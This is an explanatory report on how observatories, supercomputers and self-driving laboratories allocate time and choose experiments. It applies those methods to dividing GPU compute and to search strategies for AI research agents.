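STScI divides Hubble's observing time by program size before the review so that good programs of different sizes have comparable chances, according to its *HST Proposal Categories*. With a single list, a panel could give all the time to a few huge programs, or avoid them because each would displace a dozen small ones. The *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* sets aside about 1,350 orbits for programs of up to 34 orbits, 675 for medium programs, and 675 for large programs and Treasury programs, a category for especially ambitious proposals.

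The Webb telescope's selection process works reasonably well at giving proposals of different sizes similar chances. In its fifth round, one in 9.6 very small proposals succeeded, one in 14.2 small ones, one in 11.3 medium ones and one in 11.1 large ones, even though the average large program received 143 hours and the average very small one 11.

Larger requests also get more review. Reviewers grade Webb's very small proposals without meeting, panels discuss the medium ones by video, and a committee meets in person to discuss the largest. For the sixth round, STScI moved most requests of 20 to 50 hours to grading without a meeting and planned 12 discussion panels instead of 18.

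STScI gives each review panel a pool of telescope time proportional to the hours its applicants request, so a field can enlarge its share by asking for more. Writing a telescope proposal takes enough work to limit this. The same rule would be dangerous in an AI laboratory, where research agents can write requests with almost no human labor and a team could enlarge its share by having its agents write more of them.

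### Making applicants do the reviewing

By 2019, the ALMA telescope needed 158 reviewers, who each read about 100 proposals. It then adopted distributed peer review, which requires everyone who applies to review other applicants' proposals. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed the idea. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) points out that the requirement also discourages excess applications, because applicants owe a fixed number of reviews for each proposal they submit.

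At ALMA $n$ is 10, and a team that fails to deliver its reviews loses its own proposal. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) report in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* that 1,106 people wrote 15,931 reviews in 2025, nearly four for every hour of observing time. ESO uses the same method for its smaller requests, including everything in the Fast Track channel, where applicants can ask for at most 30 hours. ESO couldn't predict how many proposals its first yearly call would attract, so it set the size limit after the deadline. As ESO's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* explains, applicants didn't know which kind of review they would get. They therefore couldn't shrink a request just to reach the easier route.

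Synchrotrons are accelerators that produce intense X-rays for many experiments at once. They typically review proposals about every six months and award beam time in eight-hour shifts, with a quicker route for short measurements.

Public supercomputers are a closer parallel to an AI laboratory. The US Department of Energy awards about 60 percent of the time on its largest open machines, at Argonne and Oak Ridge, through INCITE, a yearly competition for projects too big to run elsewhere. Scientists judge the research, and computing specialists separately judge whether the code can use the machine. The remaining time goes to projects that serve the department's priorities and to a reserve that the centers' directors control.

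An award only gives a project the right to use the machine. Scheduling software then decides which job runs next. Slurm, which many supercomputers use, has a classic "fair-share" rule that gives each group a priority factor of

$$F=2^{-U/S}$$

where $S$ is the group's share of the machine and $U$ is the fraction of recent use that was its own, with older use counting for less. If five teams have equal shares, a team that has used exactly its 20 percent gets a factor of 0.5. One that has used 40 percent gets 0.25, and one that has used 10 percent gets 0.71. Nobody has to sit idle for the sake of fairness, because a team over its share can still run when no one else wants the processors. But the rule is blind to the value of the work. It suits a division among teams, after which each team chooses its own experiments.

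### How far reviewers agree

Each ALMA reviewer ranks ten proposals, and each proposal gets ten ranks. Carpenter and Corvillón found that about 26 percent of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank. When two reviewers compared the same two proposals, they agreed on the better one 56 to 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Members of ALMA's earlier panels of senior astronomers agreed no more often than this before their meetings, but agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time after discussion.

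Discussion brings the members of a panel into agreement, but a different panel might still have decided differently. In *Peer-review under review*, Patat (2018) studied this problem using the grades reviewers gave about 15,000 ESO proposals before meeting. When one reviewer placed a proposal in the top quarter, another did the same about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. For two panels of six reviewers each, he estimates with a statistical model that they would agree on 55 percent of proposals in the top quarter and 33 percent in each of the middle quarters.

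The two observatories' figures fit together. Suppose each grade is the sum of a view that the whole community shares and an independent personal error, both following bell curves, and that two reviewers' grades have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.2. The formula used earlier for decision accuracy then gives 56 percent agreement on pairs, as at ALMA. The same correlation gives an overlap of about a third between two reviewers' top quarters and 54 percent between two six-person panels, as at ESO. The average of $n$ reviewers has a correlation with the shared view of

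$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

| Reviewers | Correlation with the shared view | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 87% |

Going from one reviewer to five adds 12 points, but going from ten to twenty adds only 5 and doubles the total work. Merrifield and Saari reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that no objective ranking of proposals exists, so it isn't worth putting ever more effort into making the list precise.

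The shared view may be wrong. Later citations would be one way to check it, but Carpenter and Corvillón didn't examine them, and they warn that such a study would have to follow projects for years and allow for many other influences. It would also leave out most rejected proposals, because they produce no data and no paper. An AI laboratory can fill that gap by running a few of the experiments it rejected.

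### Hiding the applicants' names

Hubble's reviewers stopped seeing applicants' names in 2018. In that round, 8.7 percent of women's proposals succeeded, compared with 8.0 percent of men's, which reversed the usual pattern. With only a few hundred proposals, a gap that small could easily be chance. Webb's reviewers have never seen applicants' names. A news report reposted by Women in Astronomy (2022) explains that this is meant to keep reviewers focused on the science rather than on who proposed it.

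In ALMA's longer record, the most experienced applicants, those who had applied in every round, lost part of their advantage. The decline began in 2019, when ALMA stopped identifying the leader of each team but still used panels, so Carpenter and Corvillón attribute it to anonymity rather than to distributed review. Several other things changed in those years, and the data can't show whether reviewers had overrated the experienced applicants or whether the names had helped them judge who would finish the work.

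Knowing who proposed an experiment is probably more useful in a laboratory, where a team's record of past forecasts is a good guide to how far to trust its next one. A manager could hide the names while reviewers judge the idea, then consider the team's record. STScI does something similar for Webb, checking a team's expertise only after reviewers have ranked the proposals.

### Proposals written by AI

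In an ESO survey with 827 responses, Patat found that 20 to 30 percent of participants used language models to prepare proposals and about 3 percent used them to review proposals. It is hard to tell how much of the recent growth in applications this explains. Webb received 24 percent more proposals in 2026 than a year earlier and Hubble only about 6 percent more, although much the same community applies to both telescopes and has the same tools.

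STScI allows AI-written text if applicants disclose it. Its *JWST Key Policies* lists disqualification as the penalty for failing to disclose it or for citing papers that don't exist. Nearly identical proposals from the same team also risk rejection. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz remind applicants that selection "is not a lottery" in which more entries mean a better chance, and mention that the people who submitted the most proposals in the fifth round had none accepted. STScI is also looking for more reviewers, and has warned sixth-round applicants that they may have to review in the seventh.

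AI could also do some of the reviewing. *AstroReview* (2025) proposes a set of language-model agents that assess a telescope proposal's novelty and feasibility and then check their own reviews. STScI bars its reviewers from uploading proposals to such tools because that would break confidentiality. This concern hardly applies to a company using its own models.

Bias toward AI-written requests is harder to avoid. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), people and three language models wrote one-page plans for the same eight projects. Four human reviewers rated the human and AI plans about equally. Two newer models, which were not told who wrote each plan, scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones on a five-point scale. With only 32 plans, the size of the gap is uncertain, but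 one point would easily decide a close competition. A laboratory that uses an AI judge should first have one model rewrite all the requests in a common format, so that teams that write their own are not at a disadvantage.

### Drawing lots near the cutoff

If reviewers can barely tell the proposals near the cutoff apart, many of their decisions already depend on chance. Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, now acknowledge this and draw lots among proposals of similar merit.

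Drawing some of the winners at random loses little quality. Suppose 100 proposals compete for ten places, and the committee accepts the top five and draws the other five at random from the next ten. If the grades follow a bell curve, the committee loses about 4 percent of the quality gained by choosing the top ten rather than ten at random. The lottery also lets the committee skip its longest arguments. Because the draw is random, the committee can later compare its higher-graded and lower-graded winners as a fair test of whether the grades were meaningful.

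A lottery rewards people for entering more often, which is the wrong incentive when agents write the proposals, so each team should get a fixed number of entries.

### Dividing a shared GPU cluster

Suppose five teams share a machine that supplies 50,000 GPU-hours over the period in which the invented team spends its 10,000. The company could borrow the telescopes' pools, reserve and graded review:

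| Pool | GPU-hours | Largest request | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowance | 10,000 | 2,000 per team | The team itself |
| Medium programs | 15,000 | 3,000 | Two reviewers, no meeting |
| Large programs | 20,000 | 10,000 | Five reviewers and a meeting |
| Reserve | 5,000 | 1,000 | The head of research, within a day |

The free allowance exists because reviewing a small request costs more than running it. If staff time costs $100 an hour, five reviewers who spend half an hour each cost $250. At the prices used earlier, that is at least four times the cost of a 20-hour run, but only 1 to 2 percent of the cost of an 8,000-hour program. The fixed allowance also limits what agents can do, however many proposals they write. A duty to review wouldn't limit them, since they could write the reviews too.

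The hypothetical team can run its whole first screening round, which takes 1,280 GPU-hours, without approval. It then uses the 64 results from that round to support its application for another 8,000 GPU-hours. Reviewers should judge the plan as a whole, as telescope panels do.

The reserve needs a definite size and period. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. A promise of a fixed number of GPU-hours each month would have been easier to check.

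OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2025 that executives usually divide the company's processors between research and products, the heads of research divide their part among projects, and a small operations team moves processors as projects end. This is closer to a director's discretion than to review by a telescope committee. It is fast, and the people deciding know the projects well, but it produces no grades that anyone could later compare with results.

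### What a GPU cluster can do that a telescope can't

Telescope time reserved for urgent observations may go unused if nothing urgent happens. On a GPU cluster, low-priority jobs can fill the reserve until someone needs it. A job that saves its state every hour loses half an hour of work on average when interrupted, so interrupting one on 64 GPUs wastes about 32 GPU-hours plus the time to restart. The company therefore has little reason to ration interruptions as strictly as STScI does, except for very large runs, which need hundreds of GPUs at once and lose many more GPU-hours each time they stop.

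The company can also release an award in stages. If the invented team finds that it can skip the last 14 runs of its factorial design, it can return 2,240 GPU-hours to the pool. Teams that gain nothing from returning hours will find a use for them, so the company could, for example, let a team keep a quarter of what it returns for its next project.

Machine learning differs most from these facilities in how quickly results arrive. Webb's applicants wait five months just for a decision, so the committee has to predict which projects will succeed. In *DataDecide*, small runs picked the better of two datasets about 80 percent of the time. If machine-learning researchers agree with each other no more than astronomers do, a single reviewer comparing two proposals would match the field's shared opinion, which may be wrong, about 65 percent of the time. When a small run can test a proposal, the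 run is cheaper than the review and probably more accurate.

Reviewers are still needed to judge work that has no useful small version, such as a method that helps only at large scale, and to compare projects with different aims. ESO normally drops the proposals with the lowest initial grades before its panels meet, but brings back any that reviewers strongly disagreed about. A laboratory could test such disputed proposals with a small run instead of discussing them in a meeting.

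## How self-driving laboratories choose their next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks one experiment or a small batch, robots carry it out, and the result informs the next choice, whereas a telescope committee chooses a year's observations before seeing any of their results. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first such laboratory for materials research appeared less than a decade earlier and that they are now common in chemistry and materials science. These laboratories chose experiments automatically before language-model agents existed, mostly by Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for finding the best design when each test is slow or expensive.

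### Going round the loop

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the general procedure. In a laboratory it works like this:

1. The researchers define the search space, which is the list of variables and the range allowed for each, such as a temperature between 40 and 100 °C. They also choose the result to maximize.
2. The robots run a few experiments spread across that space.
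3. The software fits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the results of untried experiments and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. An acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction and the uncertainty, gives every candidate a score.
5. The robots run the candidate with the highest score, the software adds the result to its data, and the loop returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

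The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar experiments give similar results. Suppose a chemist expects a reaction to have a yield (the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product) of 50 percent at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a run at 60 °C then gives 80 percent, the model predicts a higher yield at 70 °C too, but its prediction for 100 °C barely changes.

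| Temperature | Correlation with the yield at 60 °C | New prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 70 °C | 0.80 | 74% | 12 |
| 80 °C | 0.41 | 62% | 18 |
| 100 °C | 0.03 | 51% | 20 |

If the correlation is $\rho$, the prediction moves from 50 by $\rho$ times the surprise of 30 points, and the standard deviation shrinks to $20\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With many measurements $y$ and a prior mean $m$, the same calculation uses matrices:

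$$\mu(x)=m+k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}(y-m)\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}k(x)$$

$K$ contains the covariances between the experiments already run, and $k(x)$ contains those between the new candidate $x$ and each past experiment. A function called the kernel gives these covariances. The table uses a common kernel, in which two experiments a distance $d$ apart have correlation $e^{-\alpha d^2}$. If measurements are noisy, the software adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$.

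The value of $\alpha$ determines how far each result influences the surrogate's predictions for other experiments. Software usually estimates $\alpha$ from the data, but with only a few results the estimate can be badly wrong, which makes the surrogate overconfident. Adesiji and colleagues describe a remedy by Ziomek and colleagues, who combined several Gaussian processes with different values of $\alpha$. On two materials datasets, the combined method found the best result with 40 percent fewer trials than two standard ways of estimating $\alpha$.

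### Two rules that choose different experiments

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, $f^*$, counting zero if it does worse:

$$\text{EI}(x)=E\big[\max(f(x)-f^*,0)\big]=\sigma(x)\,L\!\left(\frac{f^*-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

$L$ is the function we used to calculate the value of perfect information for the optimizer change. Here, the best recipe so far replaces the default decision.

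A laboratory that wants to learn about its system can instead choose experiments by their expected information gain. Under the earlier formula, testing a candidate is expected to give $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2(x)/t^2)$ bits about that candidate's own yield, where $t$ is again the standard deviation of the test error.

Suppose the best recipe so far yields 70 percent and $t$ is 3 points. Three candidates are so different that a result for one gives no information about the others. The surrogate makes the following predictions for them.

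| Candidate | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best recipe, slightly warmer | 71% | 2 | 1.4 points | 0.3 bits |
| A new solvent | 68% | 8 | 2.3 points | 1.5 bits |
| A new catalyst | 45% | 15 | 0.3 points | 2.4 bits |

Expected improvement picks the new solvent, which has a 40 percent chance of beating 70, possibly by a lot. Information gain picks the new catalyst because its yield is the most uncertain, even though it has only a 5 percent chance of beating 70. If the laboratory ran the candidate with the highest predicted yield, it would choose the warmer version and could use its whole budget on small adjustments to one recipe.

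Suppose the robots try the new solvent and measure 78 percent. The surrogate's estimate for it rises from 68 to about 77, and the standard deviation falls from 8 to 2.8. The expected improvement of the warmer version over this new best result drops almost to zero. Predictions also rise for recipes that use the new solvent at other temperatures, so the robots will probably try one of those next.

Expected improvement assumes that a measurement reveals the true yield and that the laboratory will use only a recipe it has tested. The knowledge gradient needs neither assumption. If $\mu^*_n$ is the highest predicted yield anywhere after $n$ experiments, then

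$$\text{KG}(x)=E\big[\mu^*_{n+1}-\mu^*_n\mid x_{n+1}=x\big]$$

This is the value of sample information from the earlier section, recalculated for every candidate after each result. It is 1.7 points for the new solvent, 0.2 for the new catalyst and 0.1 for the warmer version. A rule called entropy search measures information gain, but counts only information about which candidate is best. All of these rules plan only one experiment ahead. Other methods plan several ahead, but Frazier reports that their approximation errors and extra computation often outweigh the benefit.

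### Why information gain is costly to compute

The formula for information gain was simple because a Gaussian process makes normally distributed predictions. Many laboratories want to learn about something less convenient, such as the reaction rates $\theta$ inside a chemical simulator. For an experiment with design $\xi$, the definition can also take this form:

$$\text{EIG}(\xi)=E_{\theta,y}\big[\ln p(y\mid\theta,\xi)-\ln p(y\mid\xi)\big]$$

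The first term is easy to compute, because the simulator gives the probability of a result once the rates are known. The second is the probability of the same result when the rates are unknown, which requires averaging over every plausible set of rates. The software has to repeat that average for each imagined result. With 10,000 imagined results and 100 sets of rates for each, scoring one candidate takes a million calculations.

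*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* gives the mean squared error of this nested method, which shrinks as $a/N+b/M^2$, where $N$ is the number of outer samples, $M$ is the number of inner samples for each outer one, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many outer samples and ten times as many inner ones. That is 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

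The laboratory can learn an approximation to $p(y\mid\xi)$ once and reuse it for every imagined result, so that the two amounts of computation add instead of multiplying. This gives an upper bound on the information gain. Learning an approximation to the updated beliefs about $\theta$ gives a lower bound. If one candidate's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the laboratory can choose between them without an exact figure. Another method removes the bias of the nested estimate by combining inner averages of different sizes, so that reducing the error tenfold takes the ordinary 100 times as much computation.

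A third approach does most of the computing before the laboratory starts. Deep adaptive design trains a neural network on simulated experiments to choose the next design directly from the results so far. Each choice then takes almost no time, and because the training rewards information from the whole series, the network's choices also account for later experiments. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* warns that these methods can go seriously wrong if the simulator doesn't match reality, and that simple heuristics can work better when nobody can build an accurate one.

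### Allowing for cost and for cheaper tests

When experiments use different amounts of resources, the simplest adjustment is to divide each experiment's score by the amount it uses. The invented team did this when it valued a 20-hour proxy run at ten production hours per research hour. Apart from the unit, that figure was the run's knowledge gradient divided by its 20 research hours.

Multi-fidelity optimization extends this to tests of different accuracy. The surrogate includes test size as a variable and estimates from past results how closely small tests agree with large ones. At each step, the software scores every combination of candidate and test size and runs the one with the most value relative to the resources it uses. Successive halving, by contrast, fixes the test sizes and the number of candidates kept after each round in advance.

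For example, a full test of the new solvent takes ten hours and is worth 1.7 points. Suppose the result of a one-hour test in a tiny vial has a correlation of 0.7 with the true yield. By the same formula, the vial test is worth 1.0 point, or about 60 percent of the value in a tenth of the time. The knowledge gradient suits this problem better than expected improvement because a vial result can't be the best full-size result and is useful only for predicting how a full test would turn out.

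As with small training runs, the correlation has to come from similar candidates that the laboratory has tested at both sizes.

### How many experiments the algorithms save

*A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) describes a well-known early system, a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and operated its instruments. It searched for better photocatalyst mixtures for producing hydrogen from water using light. According to ChemistryViews, the team first screened 30 candidate ingredients, and the robot then ran 688 experiments in eight days. A Bayesian search chose these experiments in batches, adjusting ten variables. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

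Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* reports that the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, which comes to one experiment every 15 minutes. Testing every combination of the ten variables at just three levels each would have taken 59,049 experiments. But the sixfold improvement is relative to the starting mixtures, so it doesn't show how much better the algorithm was than random choice.

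To measure how much an algorithm speeds up the search, researchers need a second campaign that chooses experiments by a reference method. Adesiji and colleagues define the acceleration factor as the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the number the algorithm needs. Random search is a convenient reference because its progress is predictable. For example, it takes 69 random experiments to have an even chance of hitting the top 1 percent of the search space, so an algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

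The 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues collected range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of six. The results depend heavily on the reference method. A Latin hypercube, in the second row below, spreads experiments evenly over the range of each variable. The table leaves out two comparisons with people.

| Reference method | Results | Median acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
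| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |

The grid figures look impressive partly because a grid spends most of its experiments in regions where little changes, which makes it a poor way to find a peak. Two of the six figures also come from one study, in which Gongora and colleagues tested the toughness of small structures with four design variables. Their grid had 600 designs, and they tested each three times. The acceleration factor is 18 if the target is the best result the grid found, and 56 if it is the best result the algorithm found.

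The factor over random search also depends on the surrogate, and ranged from 2 to 8 across the surrogates that Liang and colleagues tested on toughness data. Of the 33 figures, 19 come from replaying stored data, with the algorithm choosing among experiments that someone had already run. Only seven come from two separate physical campaigns. Of the 111 papers that Adesiji and colleagues found on self-driving laboratories, only about 40 percent measured performance directly, and researchers whose algorithm did no better than chance may have been less likely to report the comparison. A factor of about five over random search is a reasonable guess for a typical problem, but it could easily be two.

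The advantage is also temporary. The algorithms' lead over random search in the best result found usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random search eventually covers the space too. The algorithms tended to accelerate the search more when there were more variables. In simulations, noise barely changed the size of the peak lead, but it greatly delayed the peak when results changed abruptly across the space.

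Experts are a stronger baseline than random search. Adesiji and colleagues describe a study by Shields and colleagues, who had 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer each try to improve the yield of the same reaction, using stored results with ten variables. The chemists started with knowledge the optimizer lacked, and after five experiments their yields were 15 percent higher. But the optimizer made better use of the results that followed, and by the fifteenth experiment its average had passed theirs. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

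### What the A-Lab made

Running fewer experiments is useful only if the laboratory measures the right thing. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. It checks each product by X-ray diffraction, which compares the pattern of scattered X-rays with the one expected for the target, and adjusts the recipe based on the result. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues announced that the lab had synthesized "novel materials".

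Leeman and colleagues replied in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They doubted that the automated analysis of the diffraction patterns was reliable and pointed out that it neglected compositional disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. The predicted compounds were ordered, with each element in its own position, but a known disordered compound can produce a very similar pattern.

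According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a 2026 correction to the A-Lab paper upholds 36 of the 40 reported successes and marks the other four as inconclusive. The correction also limits the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. The amended result is that the A-Lab made 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) cites the paper with "inorganic materials" in its title instead of "novel materials".

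The critics were largely right about novelty, but most of the identifications survived scrutiny. The A-Lab made the intended material in about 63 percent of cases, which is strong evidence for automated synthesis but much weaker evidence for automated discovery. People sometimes confuse this dispute with one over GNoME, a large set of computer-predicted crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that those crystals were at once novel, credible and useful, but their criticism doesn't concern anything the A-Lab made.

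Other teams have had the same trouble. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites Prein and colleagues, who made 7 of 16 predicted materials, six of which had already appeared in the literature. It explains that researchers can judge disorder from powder diffraction only by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model, and that a compound missing from the standard crystal database may still appear in a published paper. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends using a second, independent kind of measurement and counting attempted, reported and confirmed compounds separately. Machine-learning teams face a similar risk when software optimizes one benchmark score. They could separately count the proposals they tried, the apparent gains and the gains that a fresh run confirmed.

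### Language models in the laboratory

Language models can suggest variables that nobody has listed, which Bayesian optimization can't do, and several groups have used them to propose laboratory experiments. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a project with OpenAI in which GPT-5.4 and the company's own system, Maria, picked a research area, wrote proposals, rated them and ran the experiments in a robotic laboratory. The project improved a reaction that medicinal chemists use to join molecules. In a later project with Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 and Maria took 31 days to develop and confirm a new "one-pot" process, which makes drug-like molecules in a single vessel. In *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, the partners describe this work as done "near-autonomously".

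Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that generate and rank hypotheses, has also been connected to laboratory equipment, though with more human involvement. *AI accelerating scientific discovery* (Meyer) and *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) both report that it worked with a chemical vapor deposition reactor, a furnace that grows thin layers of material from hot gases. The reactor was semi-automated, and Co-Scientist used it to design a safer way of making MXenes, a family of layered materials usually made by hazardous etching. The product was layered and resembled the target, but the team hasn't yet confirmed its atomic structure.

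People led this part of the work and gave feedback over 25 rounds, as TechFeed reports, so it was not a self-driving laboratory in the usual sense. In a separate test, the system adapted recipes to the available equipment in minutes, and the researchers grew single layers of three semiconductors at the first attempt. The University of Chicago has a closed-loop system that grows thin films by physical vapor deposition. It runs each experiment, measures the film and sends the result to a machine-learning model that guides the next attempt, according to UChicago News' *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own*.

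Most language-model systems also choose experiments differently from the older laboratories. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, draw their hypotheses from published literature and use a language model's judgment to compare them. They don't calculate how much each experiment would reduce a stated uncertainty. Without calibrated probabilities, a laboratory has no good way to decide whether another experiment is worth running. *Model Discovery Agent* instead combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design.

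The results from the 50 chemists suggest that a language model with broad knowledge of chemistry could choose the variables, the ranges and the first few experiments, where the experts did best, and a surrogate model could take over once there are results to learn from. But a language model may not match an experienced chemist even at the start. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* notes that these models have the knowledge in papers and textbooks but lack the practical knowledge scientists build up through years of failed attempts.

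### What machine-learning research has in common with these laboratories

Bayesian optimization works best under fairly narrow conditions. Frazier puts the usual limits at about 20 variables and a few hundred experiments. The goal has to be a number the laboratory can measure after each run, and results have to arrive soon enough to guide the next choice. It also helps if small changes to a variable usually cause small changes in the result.

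Tuning a training recipe meets these conditions well, and machine-learning researchers have used Bayesian optimization for it since about 2012. If the invented team wanted to tune four numerical settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and share of code in the training data, it would need 40 to 80 runs at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. At 20 GPU-hours per run, that is 800 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Feedback could be about as fast as the robotic chemist's, since a 20-GPU-hour run split perfectly across 64 GPUs would finish in 19 minutes. Training a small model rarely splits that efficiently, so the team would probably run several settings at once and update the surrogate after each batch.

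The 64 proposals are a much worse fit. At 10 to 20 runs per variable, they would need 640 to 1,280 runs, but the whole budget covers only 500 runs of the smallest size. Each proposal is also either in the recipe or out of it, and there is no obvious distance between a new optimizer and a new data filter. A Gaussian process needs a meaningful distance to predict one result from another. The team could describe each proposal by features, such as which part of the recipe it changes and how similar changes did in the past, but it would need a long record of earlier experiments to learn which features matter. For the eight survivors, the factorial design needs only 16 runs, compared with 80 to 160 at 10 to 20 runs per variable.

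The team can only partly measure its goal. Software can automatically measure the loss of a small model, but the team cares about the production model, which it will train only once. The A-Lab had a similar problem, because matching a diffraction pattern did not establish that it had made a new compound. Outside chemists found this problem after publication.

A self-driving laboratory searches a space that people have already defined. Much of the progress in machine learning has come from adding something to that space, such as a new kind of layer or a new source of data. A surrogate fitted to results on learning rates can't predict the effect of a layer that nobody has invented. Someone has to propose the layer first, and research agents have made such proposals easy to produce.

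## Methods for letting AI agents choose which experiments to run

The surrogate models that guide self-driving laboratories are hard to apply to a research agent's proposals because the proposals are programs. Designers usually give the agent a simple rule for what to try next instead, or ask a language model to choose.

### The search tree

Most agents that improve machine-learning code repeat the same loop:

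1. Select an earlier solution, called the parent.
2. Have a language model write a changed version, called the child.
3. Run the child, which usually means training a model.
4. Record its score on held-out (validation) data.
5. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out, then submit the version with the best validation score.

The versions form a tree with the starting program at its root. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, reduces the tree to a single line. It makes one change to the current version, keeps the change if the validation score improves, and discards it otherwise. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, explains that every run in Karpathy's setup lasts exactly five minutes, whatever the agent changes. This makes runs easy to compare, but it favors changes that improve the score quickly.

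The winner's curse is a more serious problem for an agent that keeps a change whenever it improves the score. Suppose the agent has tried 100 changes that make no difference. It will have kept the version with the luckiest score, which is about 2.5 standard deviations of seed noise better than that version's true performance. A change with a real benefit of one standard deviation then has only about an 8 percent chance of beating that score, compared with 76 percent against a baseline measured once. Occasionally rerunning the current version with a new seed, and using the new score for comparisons, would fix this.

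Other agents keep several versions so they can return to an earlier one when a line of work fails. The table lists six agents by their average improvement in the study described below.

| Agent | What it builds on next | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | The best version in the current stage (of four), with a written journal of past results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | The current version only | 0.192 |
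| AIDE | The best working version, with occasional repairs to broken ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Mostly strong versions from several evolving populations, plus some random ones | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Each idea in turn from a list written at the start | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Branches with high average scores, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried | 0.132 |

### Simple and elaborate searches compared

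*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares six agents that differ only in their search strategies. All six use the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing code and running experiments. Each agent attempted 18 tasks, in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, three times each, with a budget of 100 experiments per run, for 324 runs in total. For most tasks, the score is the gain over a published baseline on hidden test data, as a fraction of the metric's full range.

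The simplest rule nearly matched the most elaborate one. Zou and colleagues think this is because the two suit different tasks. On the nine tasks where small edits often helped, Autoresearch had the highest average, 0.349. On the other nine it averaged 0.035, about half of AI Scientist v2's 0.067. A keep-if-better rule, like one-at-a-time testing, misses changes that help only in combination. The researchers' explanation is plausible but partly circular, because they sorted the tasks by what the agents found in the same runs.

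They then built AdaptiveSearch, which starts out like Autoresearch. If its best score has barely improved over 50 experiments, it switches to as many as three branches, each of which must begin with a different kind of idea. It averaged 0.208. Judging by the spread between repeated runs, each agent's average has a standard error of about 0.01, so AdaptiveSearch's lead over the next-best agent could easily be chance. AdaptiveSearch also uses constants taken from the earlier runs on the same tasks.

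Runs that beat the baseline early tended to finish higher, except on the nine tasks where improvements were rare. A slow start on such a task therefore isn't a reason to stop an agent. Neither the variety of solutions an agent tried nor the number of tokens it used was related to its final result.

Simple methods also did better in a more recent comparison. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 15 medical prediction tasks, using the model Qwen3.8 Flash and 12 hours per run. Autoresearch scored 0.518, AIDE 0.474 and AI Scientist v2 0.355, partly because 12 of AI Scientist v2's 45 runs produced no valid submission. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, scored 0.517 with no prescribed search rule. A team could reasonably start with a keep-if-better loop and broaden the search only when progress stalls.

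### Choosing among candidates before running them

All of these agents run nearly everything they write. When compute is scarce, it makes more sense to write many versions and run only the most promising. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added such a choice to AIRA-dojo, a relative of AIRA that always builds on the version with the best validation score. Each step works like this:

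1. The agent writes 15 changed versions of the parent, each with a plan and code.
2. A language model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. It also sees earlier solutions from the tree and their scores.
3. The agent runs only the winner and adds it to the tree.

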